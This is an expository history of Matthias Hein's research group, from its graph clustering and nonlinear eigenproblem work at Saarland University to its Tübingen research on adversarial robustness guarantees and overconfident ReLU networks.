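# Matthias Hein's machine learning group, from Saarland University to Tübingen

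## Graph clustering at Saarland University, 2007–2016

Matthias Hein leads a machine learning research group at the University of Tübingen. The group's mission, according to its university page, is trustworthy machine learning. That covers explaining what models do, recognising out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike a model's training data) and, in particular, adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer under any change to the input of an agreed kind and size. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The group's AutoAttack, from 2020, is a set of four attacks for measuring the adversarial robustness of image classifiers.

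In the group's first decade, at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, Hein and his students became known for their work on the mathematics of clustering, or sorting unlabelled data into groups.

### The graph Laplacian and its limit

Hein studied physics in Tübingen and was a member of Bernhard Schölkopf's group at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, also in Tübingen, from 2002 to 2007. In November 2005 he defended his doctoral thesis, *Geometrical Aspects of Statistical Learning Theory*, at the Technical University of Darmstadt, with Schölkopf as second referee.

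Much of the work from those years concerns similarity graphs. A similarity graph is a network whose nodes are data points and whose weighted edges record how alike two points are. Write wᵢⱼ for the weight of the edge between points i and j, W for the matrix of all these weights, and D for the diagonal matrix that lists each node's total edge weight. The simplest graph Laplacian is the matrix D − W. For any function f that assigns a number fᵢ to each node, this matrix yields the sum

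½ Σ wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²

which is small when strongly connected nodes have similar values. The graph Laplacian thus measures how much a function varies between connected nodes.

Data with many coordinates often lie close to a surface of far fewer dimensions. Photographs of one object from different angles, for example, have thousands of pixels each, but only the angle varies. The Laplacian on a curved surface, called the Laplace–Beltrami operator, describes how heat spreads across it. If a graph Laplacian built from a sample of the data approaches that operator as the sample grows, algorithms that use only the graph are in effect working with the geometry of the underlying surface.

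Hein, Audibert and von Luxburg, in *Graph Laplacians and their convergence on random neighborhood graphs*, published in 2007, worked out when this happens for the three graph Laplacians in common use. They let the number of points n grow while the neighbourhood radius h shrinks, slowly enough that every neighbourhood still fills up with points (n·hᵐ⁺²/log n has to go to infinity, where m is the dimension of the surface). If the points cover the surface evenly, all three versions have the same limit up to a constant. With uneven sampling, which is the normal case, they disagree, and only the "random walk" version, I − D⁻¹W, converges to the natural generalization of the Laplace–Beltrami operator:

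Δₛf = Δf + (s/p) ∇p · ∇f

Here p is the density of the data, and the user can set s by reweighting the edges. When s = 0, the operator does not depend on the density, which suits a laser scan of an object, where the scanner causes the uneven sampling. When s is above zero, the operator's first non-constant eigenfunction tends to change sign where data are sparse, such as in the gap between two clusters.

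This was a good reason to expect spectral methods to find clusters, but it was not yet a proof. The convergence is pointwise, meaning it holds for one function at one location at a time. Hein and colleagues noted that nobody had proved that the clusterings themselves converge as neighbourhoods shrink.

Two press releases give different dates for Hein's move to Saarland. The university's release, which the science news service idw carried in July 2012, lists him as a professor of computer science since 2007. Bosch's *Cyber Valley*, a June 2018 release about his later chair in Tübingen, dates his teaching at Saarland from 2011. The earlier date is correct, because a 2008 conference paper gives his address as Saarbrücken and Saarland University's list of former group members includes a researcher who left in 2009. DAGM's *German Pattern Recognition Award 2011* (2011), a prize citation from the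 German pattern recognition society, describes Hein as a tenured professor, so he may have received tenure in 2011.

### Balanced cuts

Dividing data into two groups means cutting the similarity graph in two. The obvious measure of a cut is the total weight of the edges it severs, but the cut with the smallest total is often useless. Suppose that separating four of ten points from the other six severs edges of total weight 2, while detaching a single point severs one edge of weight 1. Minimizing the total weight would then detach the single point.

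A balanced cut divides a graph by removing edges of little total weight while leaving no part too small. One way to score a cut is the ratio Cheeger cut, which is the removed weight divided by the number of points on the smaller side. The four–six split scores 2/4 = 0.5 and cutting off the straggler scores 1/1 = 1, so minimizing this ratio favors the four–six split, whereas minimizing the removed weight alone would cut off the straggler. An older criterion, the ratio cut, divides the removed weight by the size of each side and adds the results. The four–six split again has the lower score, with 2/4 + 2/6 ≈ 0.83 against 1/1 + 1/9 ≈ 1.11. Both criteria have "normalized" variants that measure a side by the total edge weight of its points instead of by counting them.

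Finding the best balanced cut is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently on every graph. The standard workaround is spectral clustering, which splits data into groups using eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian. It gives each point a real number instead of assigning it to one side, and minimizes the sum of squared differences relative to the spread of the numbers. The solution is the Laplacian's second eigenvector (the first is constant and separates nothing), which computers find quickly even for very large graphs. The method then tries every threshold along the eigenvector and keeps the best cut, which gives two groups.

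All of this assumes that a similarity graph has already been built. Some people join each point to its k nearest neighbours; others join all pairs of points closer than a radius r. Most had treated this choice as a matter of taste until Maier, von Luxburg and Hein, in the 2008 paper *Influence of graph construction on graph-based clustering measures*, calculated what the normalized cut tends to on each graph as the sample grows. In the limit, the weight of the cut edges on the fixed-radius graph depends on the square of the data density along the cut. On the nearest-neighbour graph it depends on the density to the power 1 − 1/d, where d is the dimension of the data, because the distance to the kth neighbour shrinks where points crowd together. In one dimension that exponent is zero, so the density at the cut has no effect, and the best nearest-neighbour cut puts half the probability on each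 side, even if it runs straight through a cluster.

The effect also appears in finite samples. Maier and colleagues drew 2,000 points at a time from mixtures of three bell-shaped clusters and ran spectral clustering on both kinds of graph. With the same kind of graph, the results from repeated samples differed on at most 0.3 percent of the points. Switching the kind of graph moved the middle cluster from one group to the other, and the results then differed on 32 percent of the points in a one-dimensional example and 48 percent in a two-dimensional one. Two divisions into two groups can differ on at most 50 percent of the points.

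The proofs cover only unweighted graphs and flat cuts, but a longer follow-up, *How the result of graph clustering methods depends on the construction* (2011), showed the same dependence for the Cheeger cut. This is a problem for anyone who uses these methods, because clustering has no right answers to tune the choice of graph against. The 2008 paper won the Outstanding Student Paper Award at NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

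### p-spectral clustering

Even on a well-chosen graph, the cut that spectral clustering finds can be a good deal worse than the best one. Bühler and Hein (2009), in *Spectral Clustering based on the graph p-Laplacian*, narrowed the gap by changing an exponent. Thomas Bühler was a doctoral student in the group. In place of squared differences, the method uses differences to the power p, with p between 1 and 2, and looks for the function f that minimises

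F(f) = ½ Σ wᵢⱼ |fᵢ − fⱼ|ᵖ ÷ min over c of Σ |fᵢ − c|ᵖ

The numerator measures variation across edges, and the denominator measures how far the values spread around the best central constant c. At p = 2 the minimiser is the second eigenvector. At any other p the operator behind the numerator, the graph p-Laplacian, is nonlinear, so finding its eigenvectors requires a generalized form of the eigenvector equation, called a nonlinear eigenproblem. Bühler and Hein proved that subtracting c from the global minimiser of F still gives the second eigenvector.

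The ten points from before show how p affects F. Let f be 1 on the group of four and 0 on the group of six. The numerator is then 2 for every p. At p = 2, the best c is the mean, 0.4, and the denominator is 4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16 = 2.4, so F is 0.83, which equals the ratio cut. At p = 1, the best c is the median, 0, and the denominator is 4, so F is 0.5, which equals the ratio Cheeger cut.

So F agrees with a balanced-cut criterion whenever f takes only two values. At p = 2, however, the minimiser usually takes many values, because squaring favours gradual changes. Ten steps of 0.1 contribute 0.1 in total, while a single jump of 1 contributes 1. The eigenvector's values therefore change gradually across the graph, and there may be no threshold that gives a good cut. At p = 1 the ten small steps contribute as much as the single jump, so gradual changes are no longer favoured. In a test with two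 interlocking half-moons of points under heavy noise, the eigenvector's values were scattered over an interval at p = 2 and gathered around two peaks at p = 1.1.

The paper's main theorem shows that if the best possible normalized Cheeger cut is h, thresholding the second eigenvector gives a cut of at most p·h^(1/p). For h = 0.05, this bound is 0.45 at p = 2 and 0.10 at p = 1.2, and it approaches 0.05 as p falls to 1.

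The theorem applies to the true second eigenvector, but for p below 2 nobody can be sure of having found it, because a search can get stuck in a local minimum of F. Bühler and Hein start at p = 2, where linear algebra gives the global minimum, then repeatedly multiply p by 0.9 and search again from the previous solution. To get more than two clusters, they split the pieces again. They tested the method on two collections of handwritten digits, USPS (9,298 images) and MNIST (70,000), asking for ten clusters and counting an image as an error if its digit was not the most common one in its cluster.

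| p | USPS error | USPS running time (seconds) | MNIST error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (standard) | 0.233 | 10 | 0.189 |
| 1.9 | 0.142 | 81 | 0.172 |
| 1.5 | 0.133 | 456 | 0.133 |
| 1.2 | 0.137 | 4,660 | 0.129 |

On USPS, nearly all the improvement comes from the first small reduction of p below 2, which multiplies the running time by eight. The last reduction in the table takes more than an hour and slightly increases the error. On MNIST, the large drop in error comes later, between p = 1.6 and p = 1.5. Most of the remaining error arises because the method merged the fours with the nines and split the ones into two clusters. The 6,708 misplaced nines account for about three quarters of the remaining error.

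A better cut also does not always give a better clustering. On a small heart-disease dataset, the normalized version of the method lowered the Cheeger cut as p fell from 2 to 1.4, but the error rose from 0.215 to 0.356. The theoretical guarantees apply to the cut, and whether a good cut matches the categories people care about depends on the data and, as the 2008 result had shown, on the graph.

### The inverse power method

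The obvious next step was to skip the descent and work directly at p = 1, where the second eigenvalue exactly equals the best ratio Cheeger cut. But absolute values have corners, where the usual calculus-based methods fail. In *An Inverse Power Method for Nonlinear Eigenproblems with Applications in 1-Spectral Clustering*, Hein and Bühler (2010) adapted the inverse power method, a textbook procedure that finds the eigenvector of a matrix A with the smallest eigenvalue by repeatedly solving A·f_new = f_old. Each step can also be written as a small convex minimisation problem, in which every local minimum is global, and this form extends to nonlinear operators. For clustering, the method works as follows.

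1. Start from any non-constant f with median zero and compute its score, λ = ½ Σ wᵢⱼ |fᵢ − fⱼ| ÷ Σ |fᵢ|.
2. Form a vector v that is +1 where f is positive and −1 where f is negative. Where f is zero, use whatever common value makes v sum to zero. (If f is 1 on four points and 0 on six, v is 1 on the four and −2/3 on the six.)
3. Among all vectors g of length at most 1, find the one that minimises ½ Σ wᵢⱼ |gᵢ − gⱼ| − λ Σ gᵢvᵢ. This problem is convex, and a fast standard solver handles it.
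4. Subtract the median from g. The result is the new f; compute its score.
5. Stop if the score has hardly changed. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The score falls in every round until the method stops. Putting the current f into the expression in step 3 gives zero, by the definition of λ, so the minimum is zero or lower. If it is lower, the new f has a numerator smaller than λ Σ fᵢvᵢ, which is at most λ Σ |fᵢ| because no entry of v exceeds 1 in absolute value. Dividing by Σ |fᵢ| shows that the new score is below λ. If the minimum is zero, f is already an eigenvector and the method stops. Any g that makes the expression negative will lower the score, so the early rounds need not solve step 3 accurately.

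Hein and Bühler proved that the procedure converges to a non-constant eigenvector of the 1-Laplacian. They also proved that, for a split into two groups, it never does worse than standard spectral clustering if it starts from that method's answer. The second result holds because a function that is constant on the smaller side of a cut and zero elsewhere has a score equal to the ratio Cheeger cut, the procedure never raises the score, and thresholding the final f gives a cut whose value is no higher than f's score.

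They could not prove that the eigenvector the method finds is the second one, so the cut may not be optimal. They advised running the method from many random starting points and keeping the best result. Because the problem is NP-hard, a fast method that guarantees the optimum was unlikely.

On 100 random draws of the half-moons, the new method had an average error of 0.046, compared with 0.169 for standard spectral clustering and 0.058 for p-spectral clustering at p = 1.1. A rival method published the same year by Arthur Szlam and Xavier Bresson found equally good cuts at similar speed but had no proof of convergence. On the digits, with 101 runs for each split, Hein and Bühler's method found the best cuts of the four, but its error on USPS was 0.135, slightly higher than the 0.131 of both the rival method and p-spectral clustering. In practice, the new method improved on the group's earlier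 work mostly in speed. The group's software page at Saarland University marks the p-spectral code as superseded by the 1-spectral code.

The same paper applied the method to sparse principal component analysis, which looks for the directions in which data vary most while using only a few of the variables. In genetic data, for example, a direction might involve a handful of genes instead of thousands. The method only matched the best existing algorithms here, but it had now worked on two quite different problems, and the group went on to base its case for funding on this generality.

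### Recognition and grants

In 2011 Hein received the German Pattern Recognition Award, which dates from that year and goes to researchers no older than 35 (Thies, 2024, *German Pattern Recognition Award 2024*). DAGM's award citation covers the convergence of graph Laplacians, the 2008 result and the nonlinear eigenproblems. It slightly overstates the last of these by describing the new cuts as guaranteed to outperform standard spectral clustering, when the theorem guarantees only that they are no worse.

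Both clustering papers acknowledge funding from the Cluster of Excellence on Multimodal Computing and Interaction (MMCI), in which Hein was a principal investigator. Clusters of Excellence are large research groupings at German universities, funded through a national competition. The German Research Foundation (DFG) established MMCI in 2007 and renewed it in 2012. The cluster brought together Saarland's departments of computer science and language science with neighbouring institutes such as the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. The foundation also funded a separate project, *Nonlinear eigenproblems for high-dimensional data analysis*, from 2011 to 2016. According to the proposal, mathematicians had studied nonlinear eigenproblems for decades, but data analysts ignored them for lack of algorithms.

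In 2012, the European Research Council gave Hein a Starting Grant of 1.27 million euros over five years, the largest single award of this period. The year before, 4,080 researchers had applied for Starting Grants and about 12 percent succeeded, according to idw. Hein's project, NOLEPRO, aimed to make nonlinear eigenproblems nearly as easy to use as linear ones. According to the project's objective in CORDIS, the EU's research database, linear eigenproblems cannot provide robustness against outliers or eigenvectors with mostly zero entries.

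Bühler left the group in 2014 for the security firm Avira. Francesco Tudisco and Syama Sundar Rangapuram both left in 2016; Tudisco is now an associate professor at the University of Edinburgh, and Rangapuram works at Amazon Web Services, according to the group's current staff page (University of Tübingen, *Prof. Dr. Matthias Hein*).

The project's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS reports that the group identified a large class of combinatorial problems with an "exact relaxation" into a nonlinear eigenproblem, and that its solutions often beat those from linear eigenproblems by a large margin. "Exact" means that the continuous problem and the original one have the same optimum, as with the Cheeger cut at p = 1, but it does not guarantee an efficient way to find that optimum. For one family of problems, the group extended the theory of nonnegative tensors, arrays of numbers with more than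 two indices, and so enlarged the class whose largest eigenvector a computer can find efficiently. The reported applications include detecting communities in networks, assembling teams of experts and, late in the project, training neural networks.

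## First robustness guarantees and the move to Tübingen, 2016–2019

The group began turning to neural networks with the last of those applications, two years before Hein left Saarbrücken. A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to the result. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures the network's errors on the training examples. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Like the group's searches for eigenvectors, it can get stuck in a local minimum. Finding the global minimum is NP-hard in general, even for a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output).

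### Training to the global optimum

Gautier, Nguyen and Hein (2016), in *Globally Optimal Training of Generalized Polynomial Neural Networks with Nonlinear Spectral Methods*, described a class of networks that a computer can train to the global optimum. With one hidden layer, such a network gives class r the score

fᵣ(x) = Σₗ wᵣₗ (Σₘ uₗₘ xₘ)^αₗ

where u holds the weights into the hidden units and w the weights out of them. The inputs must not be negative, which suits pixel values and word counts. The weights must not be negative either, and the user fixes their overall size in advance. Instead of a usual activation function, each hidden unit raises its sum to a power αₗ of at least 1. Training also has an unusual goal: besides lowering the loss, it rewards the network for large outputs.

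In a useful network, no two hidden units can have the same power. Swapping two units with the same power leaves the network's output unchanged, so swapping them at an optimum gives another optimum. Because the optimum is unique, the two units must have identical weights, and a network made entirely of such units is trivial.

The restrictions turn training into a nonlinear eigenproblem, the group's speciality and the subject of Hein's European grant. At the optimum, the gradient with respect to the weights is a multiple of a power of the weights. The algorithm computes the gradient, raises each entry to a fixed power, rescales the result to the prescribed size and takes it as the new weights. The user can check beforehand whether this will work by computing the spectral radius (the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue) of a small matrix with one more row than there are classes. If the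 spectral radius is below 1, each round multiplies the distance between any two sets of weights by at most that number, so all starting points lead to the same solution. With a spectral radius of 0.5, for example, ten rounds reduce the bound on the remaining error about a thousandfold.

Gautier and colleagues believed this was the first practically feasible method with such a guarantee. An earlier one required the probability density of the data, which is unknown in practice. The new method also has no learning rate, the step size that users of gradient descent have to tune. The reviewers, whose reports NIPS (2016) published, questioned its practicality. One objected that the method had many parameters to tune and that the experiments had tried about 150,000 combinations. Even so, the networks beat a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier with flat boundaries, on only two of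 seven datasets. Another reviewer thought it unfair to compare a nonlinear model only with a linear one. A third feared that meeting the condition in a larger network would force the weights so low that the activation functions became almost linear, so extra layers would add little. That reviewer still recommended acceptance, calling the paper an encouraging first attempt.

Nguyen and Hein (2017), in *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, returned to more ordinary networks. They proved that, with a squared loss and a smooth activation function, almost all local minima are global if one layer has more units than there are training examples and the later layers get no wider. Few networks are that wide, although Nguyen and Hein cited one that came fairly close, with 400,000 units in a layer and 1.1 million training examples. Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018), in *Non-attracting Regions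 of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, later constructed exceptions. They also proved that in extremely wide networks of this shape, a path leads out of every bad local minimum without the loss rising.

### A radius within which the decision cannot change

Neither result concerns what a trained network does when someone tampers with its input. By 2017 researchers knew that changes too small to see could make an image classifier confidently wrong. They had published many attacks that find such changes and several defences against them, but none of the defences came with a guarantee. A successful attack shows that a network is not robust at a given input, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is, because a better attack might succeed.

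Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), both at Saarland University, presented a robustness guarantee in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. Such a guarantee is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter a model's decision on a given input. It holds whether the change comes from an attacker or a faulty sensor. The proof shows that the decision stays the same, but not that it is correct.

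Suppose a classifier computes a score fⱼ(x) for each class j and chooses the class c with the highest score. The margin over class j is f_c(x) − fⱼ(x). Let Lⱼ(R) be the largest value that the length of the gradient of f_c − fⱼ takes anywhere within distance R of x. In other words, Lⱼ(R) limits how fast the margin can change in that ball. The theorem states that the decision cannot change within the radius

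α = max over R of min { R, min over j of (f_c(x) − fⱼ(x)) ÷ Lⱼ(R) }

The proof starts from the fact that class j can overtake class c only if the margin between them falls to zero. The total fall along the straight line from x to the changed input is the integral of the margin's slope. Inside the ball, the slope is never steeper than Lⱼ(R), so the fall is at most Lⱼ(R) times the distance travelled. Losing the whole margin therefore takes a distance of at least the margin divided by Lⱼ(R). The guarantee uses the smallest of these distances over all rival classes, and it can never exceed R because the bound on the slope is only known to hold inside the ball.

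If the margin is 2 and a bound of 4 holds on a ball of radius 0.5, their ratio is 0.5. This does not exceed the ball's radius, so no change to the input shorter than 0.5 can alter the decision. On a ball of radius 0.3, the guarantee would be only 0.3. On a ball of radius 1, the bound might rise to 8, which would lower the guarantee to 0.25. Hein and Andriushchenko searched for the best radius R by repeatedly halving an interval. A class other than the runner-up can also set the limit. On the ball of radius 0.5, a third class with a margin of 3 and a bound of 10 would reduce the guaranteed radius to 0.3.

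For a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere and the guarantee is exact, but for other models the guarantee is conservative. Earlier researchers had suggested limiting each score's global Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the score can change anywhere in the input space. Hein and Andriushchenko objected that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat across each class and steep only at the boundaries between classes. A global constant depends on the steepest point, even for an input far from any boundary, while a local bound can be small where the classifier is flat.

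Lⱼ(R) is hard to compute because nobody can check every point in a ball. In a network with one hidden layer, the squared gradient length is a sum over pairs of hidden units. If the activation function's slope only increases, a simple formula gives each unit's highest and lowest slopes in the ball, and bounding every term separately bounds the sum. With more layers, the calculation has to follow almost every path through the network separately, and the amount of computation grows rapidly. The published bound for networks therefore covers only those with one hidden layer. A looser bound covers kernel methods, which score an input by its similarity to the training examples.

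The theorem also requires smooth scores. This excludes the most common activation function, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Hein and Andriushchenko used a smooth approximation of it instead. In January 2018, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* gave a simpler proof that also covers ReLU networks and includes the 2017 theorem as a special case.

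### Training for larger guarantees

The formula suggests how to train a more robust classifier. The usual loss already widens the margins, so what remains is to keep the gradients of the score differences small. Hein and Andriushchenko added a penalty to the loss, which they called Cross-Lipschitz regularization:

Ω(f) = 1/(nK²) Σᵢ Σₗ,ₘ ‖∇fₗ(xᵢ) − ∇fₘ(xᵢ)‖²

Here n is the number of training examples and K is the number of classes. The penalty is a proxy for the quantity in the theorem, because it acts only at the training points and not throughout the balls around them. Adding the same function to every score changes neither the decision nor the penalty, whereas limiting each score separately would restrict the classifier for no benefit.

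The main experiments used networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. They compared the new penalty with the standard techniques of weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. For each network, Hein and Andriushchenko calculated the guaranteed radius and ran an attack to find a change that did alter the decision. The size of the smallest change that would alter the decision lies between the guaranteed radius and the size of the change found by the attack.

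The first comparison was between the local bound and a global one. The table gives the average size of the global bound's guarantee as a fraction of the local bound's, on the MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

| Training technique | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 0.21 | 0.17 |

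The local bound was better in every case. The paper's headline figure of guarantees up to eight times better comes from dropout on CIFAR-10. For the MNIST network without any of these techniques, the bound was only about 1.4 times better.

On MNIST, the Cross-Lipschitz penalty clearly increased both the guarantees and the size of the changes that the attack needed, with similar or better accuracy. For one image of a 1, the attack needed a change of length 1.1 against the network trained with dropout, 1.2 with weight decay and 2.6 with the new penalty. In the last case the altered image lay between a 1 and an 8, so the network's new answer, 8, was defensible. But for the other digits they illustrated, Hein and Andriushchenko judged the new answers of all the neural networks clearly wrong.

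When training on CIFAR-10 included randomly rotated, cropped and recoloured images, the penalty did well on accuracy and against the attack, but its guarantees were not significantly better than those of the other techniques. Hein and Andriushchenko suspected that a network with one hidden layer was too weak for these photographs. On a third dataset, of German traffic signs, dropout gave much better accuracy than the penalty and resisted the attack about as well, although its guarantees were slightly smaller.

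They also tried the penalty on a 32-layer network. The attack then needed changes two to three times as large as with weight decay or dropout, but accuracy was slightly lower and training took ten times as long. They had no guarantee for deep networks, so a stronger attack might have succeeded with much smaller changes. They called tight guarantees for deep networks a major open problem.

### Was it the first guarantee?

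Hein and Andriushchenko wrote that they were showing formal guarantees on a classifier's robustness "for the first time". As worded, the claim is wrong, because *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) had already presented a method that, for a given family of changes, exhaustively searches a region around an input and finds any adversarial example there. But the method replaces the continuous region with a finite set of points, so its guarantee depends on those points representing the region correctly.

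Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) avoided that assumption in *Reluplex*, which appeared that February. Their program treats a ReLU network as a set of linear equations in which each unit is either on or off, and splits the problem into cases where necessary. It ends with either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists. They applied it to a network for avoiding aircraft collisions, with 300 units in six hidden layers. At one of five test inputs, the program proved that no change of up to 0.025 in each input value could alter the network's advice, and found an adversarial example at 0.05. At another, it proved robustness up to 0.1 in about four hours. Hein and Andriushchenko had no such guarantee for a deep network, although this one had only five inputs, compared with 784 pixels in an MNIST image. They cited neither of these papers.

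Hein and Andriushchenko contributed a formula that gives a robustness radius for any smooth classifier without a search through cases, and they derived a training method from it. At the same conference, Peck, Roels and colleagues (2017) also derived guarantees for neural networks, layer by layer, in *Lower bounds on the robustness to adversarial perturbations*. In a report that NIPS (2017) published, a reviewer objected that these guarantees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the changes that attacks needed. Hein and Andriushchenko described the two sizes in their own work as "not too far away" from each other, which made their guarantees more informative.

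The tutorial survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) cites Hein and Andriushchenko's result as another way to derive its central theorem, and does not describe it as the first guarantee. That theorem divides the margin by a global Lipschitz constant, the kind that Hein and Andriushchenko had rejected as too coarse for deep networks. Their judgement still holds for networks trained in the usual way, because multiplying the constants of the layers generally gives far too pessimistic a bound. Researchers have since avoided the problem by building networks in which no layer can amplify a change, so the constant for the whole network is at most 1 and a guarantee requires only a single run of the network. On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues report a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 for such a network, while an ordinary deep network changed its decision at a distance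 of about 0.07.

### The chair in Tübingen

Hein already had a result on robustness when Bosch, the engineering company, announced in June 2018 that he would take up a chair in machine learning at the University of Tübingen. Bosch endowed the chair with 5.5 million euros over ten years. It described his focus as reliable and comprehensible learning methods and gave the example of automated decisions that do not discriminate, such as a loan system that does not favour men over women. Hein called this "a goal well worth pursuing". The announcement does not mention adversarial examples.

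It does not give Hein's own reason for moving either. Michael Bolle, then head of research at Bosch, attributed the move to the appeal of Cyber Valley, an alliance of research, industry and political partners in the Stuttgart–Tübingen region. The long-term funding and old ties may also have mattered. Schölkopf, whose group Hein had left in 2007, now headed Tübingen's Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

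Hein's chair was part of the Cyber Valley initiative, whose founders included Bosch and the university. Cyber Valley's *Top researcher appointed Bosch-endowed chair* puts Bosch's support for the initiative at about seven million euros, most of it presumably for the chair. The university planned to start with five new professorships and several junior research groups. It also helps train doctoral students at the International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems. Bosch placed one of its researchers, the physicist Björn Andres, at the university to lead a group on industrial applications.

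A few months after the announcement, the university and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems gained a joint Tübingen AI Center, one of four that the federal research ministry was setting up in Germany. The ministry promised about 6.6 million euros for the first four years, from 1 October 2018, as Karbe (2018) reported in *Tübingen to host one of four new Competence Centers for Machine Learning*. The center's theme, learning systems that cope with unexpected influences and react predictably, was close to Hein's recent work, but the neuroscientist Matthias Bethge coordinated the center, and Hein is a member.

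Hein is also a member of the Cluster of Excellence "Machine Learning: New Perspectives for Science", which was new in early 2019. Ulrike von Luxburg, his co-author on the graph papers of 2007 and 2008, was one of its spokespeople. His University of Tübingen profile page lists both memberships and the Bosch chair.

Hein set up a master's degree in machine learning with von Luxburg, Philipp Hennig and Kay Nieselt, and he coordinates it. It was the first at a German university, according to *First University Master's Program in Machine Learning in Germany* (Karbe, 2019), and was due to start in the winter semester of 2019. The four-semester course is in English and has few compulsory classes, but requires a solid grounding in mathematics. Students can also take lectures in law, philosophy or ethics. Hennig said the founders wanted to train experts who understand the technology's risks as well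 as its potential.

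## Overconfident networks and stronger tests of robustness, 2019–2021

The group's work on graphs ended soon after Hein's move. In 2019 it still published papers on clustering graphs whose edges can mark two points as different, and on learning from several graphs at once. It also published error estimates for the convergence of the graph Laplacian's eigenvalues and eigenvectors, which the 2007 result on pointwise convergence had not covered. The group's news page, which runs into 2025, lists no graph papers after 2019. Robustness became the main subject, along with the related question of how confident networks are on out-of-distribution inputs.

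### Why ReLU networks become overconfident

Classifiers usually turn their scores into confidences with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each class's score and divides each result by their total. With ten classes, a network that cannot identify an input should give each class a confidence of about 0.1. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2019, proved that ReLU networks instead give one class high confidence on inputs far from the training data.

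As long as no ReLU unit switches between off (an output of zero) and on, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so each score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The on/off patterns therefore divide the input space into flat-sided regions within which the network is linear. There are finitely many regions because a finite number of units can form only so many patterns.

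Now multiply an input x by a growing factor α, which moves it outward along a straight ray. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points, so a ray that has left a region cannot return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions to cross, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. There, the score of class k is

fₖ(αx) = α (vₖ · x) + aₖ

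with vₖ and aₖ fixed. The class with the largest vₖ · x pulls ahead of every other class by an amount that grows in proportion to α, and the softmax function turns an unlimited lead into a confidence that tends to 1. With two classes and a lead of 0.5α, the confidence is 0.62 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20.

The theorem requires the vectors vₖ to differ from one another within each region, and Hein and colleagues found it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this. It also excludes a negligible set of directions in which two classes tie. Dividing all the scores by a constant before applying softmax, a common way to reduce confidence, only means that the input must be farther away before the network becomes highly confident. An option to reject uncertain inputs does not help either, because the network is confident about these inputs. The same paper proves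 that radial basis function networks, an older type that scores an input by its distance from the training examples, avoid the problem because they approach equal confidence in all classes far from the data.

### Training on noise

The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and an image cannot be infinitely far from the training data. Standard networks were still highly confident about images of pure noise. To correct this, Hein and colleagues proposed adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET). They modelled it on adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated during training.

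In ACET, half of each training batch is blurred noise, made either by shuffling the pixels of training images or by generating random images. For each noise image, the method searches for the nearby image on which the network is most confident, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then trains the network to spread its confidence evenly across the classes on that image. A simpler variant, CEDA, trains on the noise images without this search. The table gives the average confidence in the top class for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

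| Input | Standard training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise after an attack | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Adversarial examples | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

The search is needed because training on noise alone leaves confident predictions right next to the noise, as CEDA's 0.985 shows. ACET also lowered confidence on adversarial examples, which the network never saw in training, without hurting accuracy. But it made no difference on CIFAR-100, whose photographs show objects the network had never learned. Such photographs are much closer than noise to the unfamiliar inputs a deployed classifier would receive.

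An ACET network is still a ReLU network, so the theorem applies to it. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9 percent confident. On CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1 after standard training and 45.3 after ACET. On MNIST it rose from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵, but on CIFAR-100 it was 9.9 with both methods. They concluded that only a change of architecture could remove the problem.

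### Guarantees far from the data

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, made such a change. They kept the ReLU network but added two density estimates. One gives the density of an input among images from the task, and the other gives its density among images in general, for which they used a collection of 80 million small pictures. If r is the ratio of the first density to the second, q(y) is the network's confidence in class y and M is the number of classes, the new confidence is

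p(y) = (r · q(y) + 1/M) ÷ (r + 1)

Suppose the network is 99 percent sure of one of ten classes, and r is the density for the task's images divided by the density for images in general. The adjusted confidence is 98 percent if r = 100, 55 percent if r = 1 and 11 percent if r = 0.01. Each density is a sum of bell curves, and training keeps the curves for images in general wider than those for the task. Far from the data, the narrower curves approach zero faster, so r tends to zero and the confidence in each of the M classes tends to 1/M. The adjustment never changes the network's decision because it keeps the classes in the same order.

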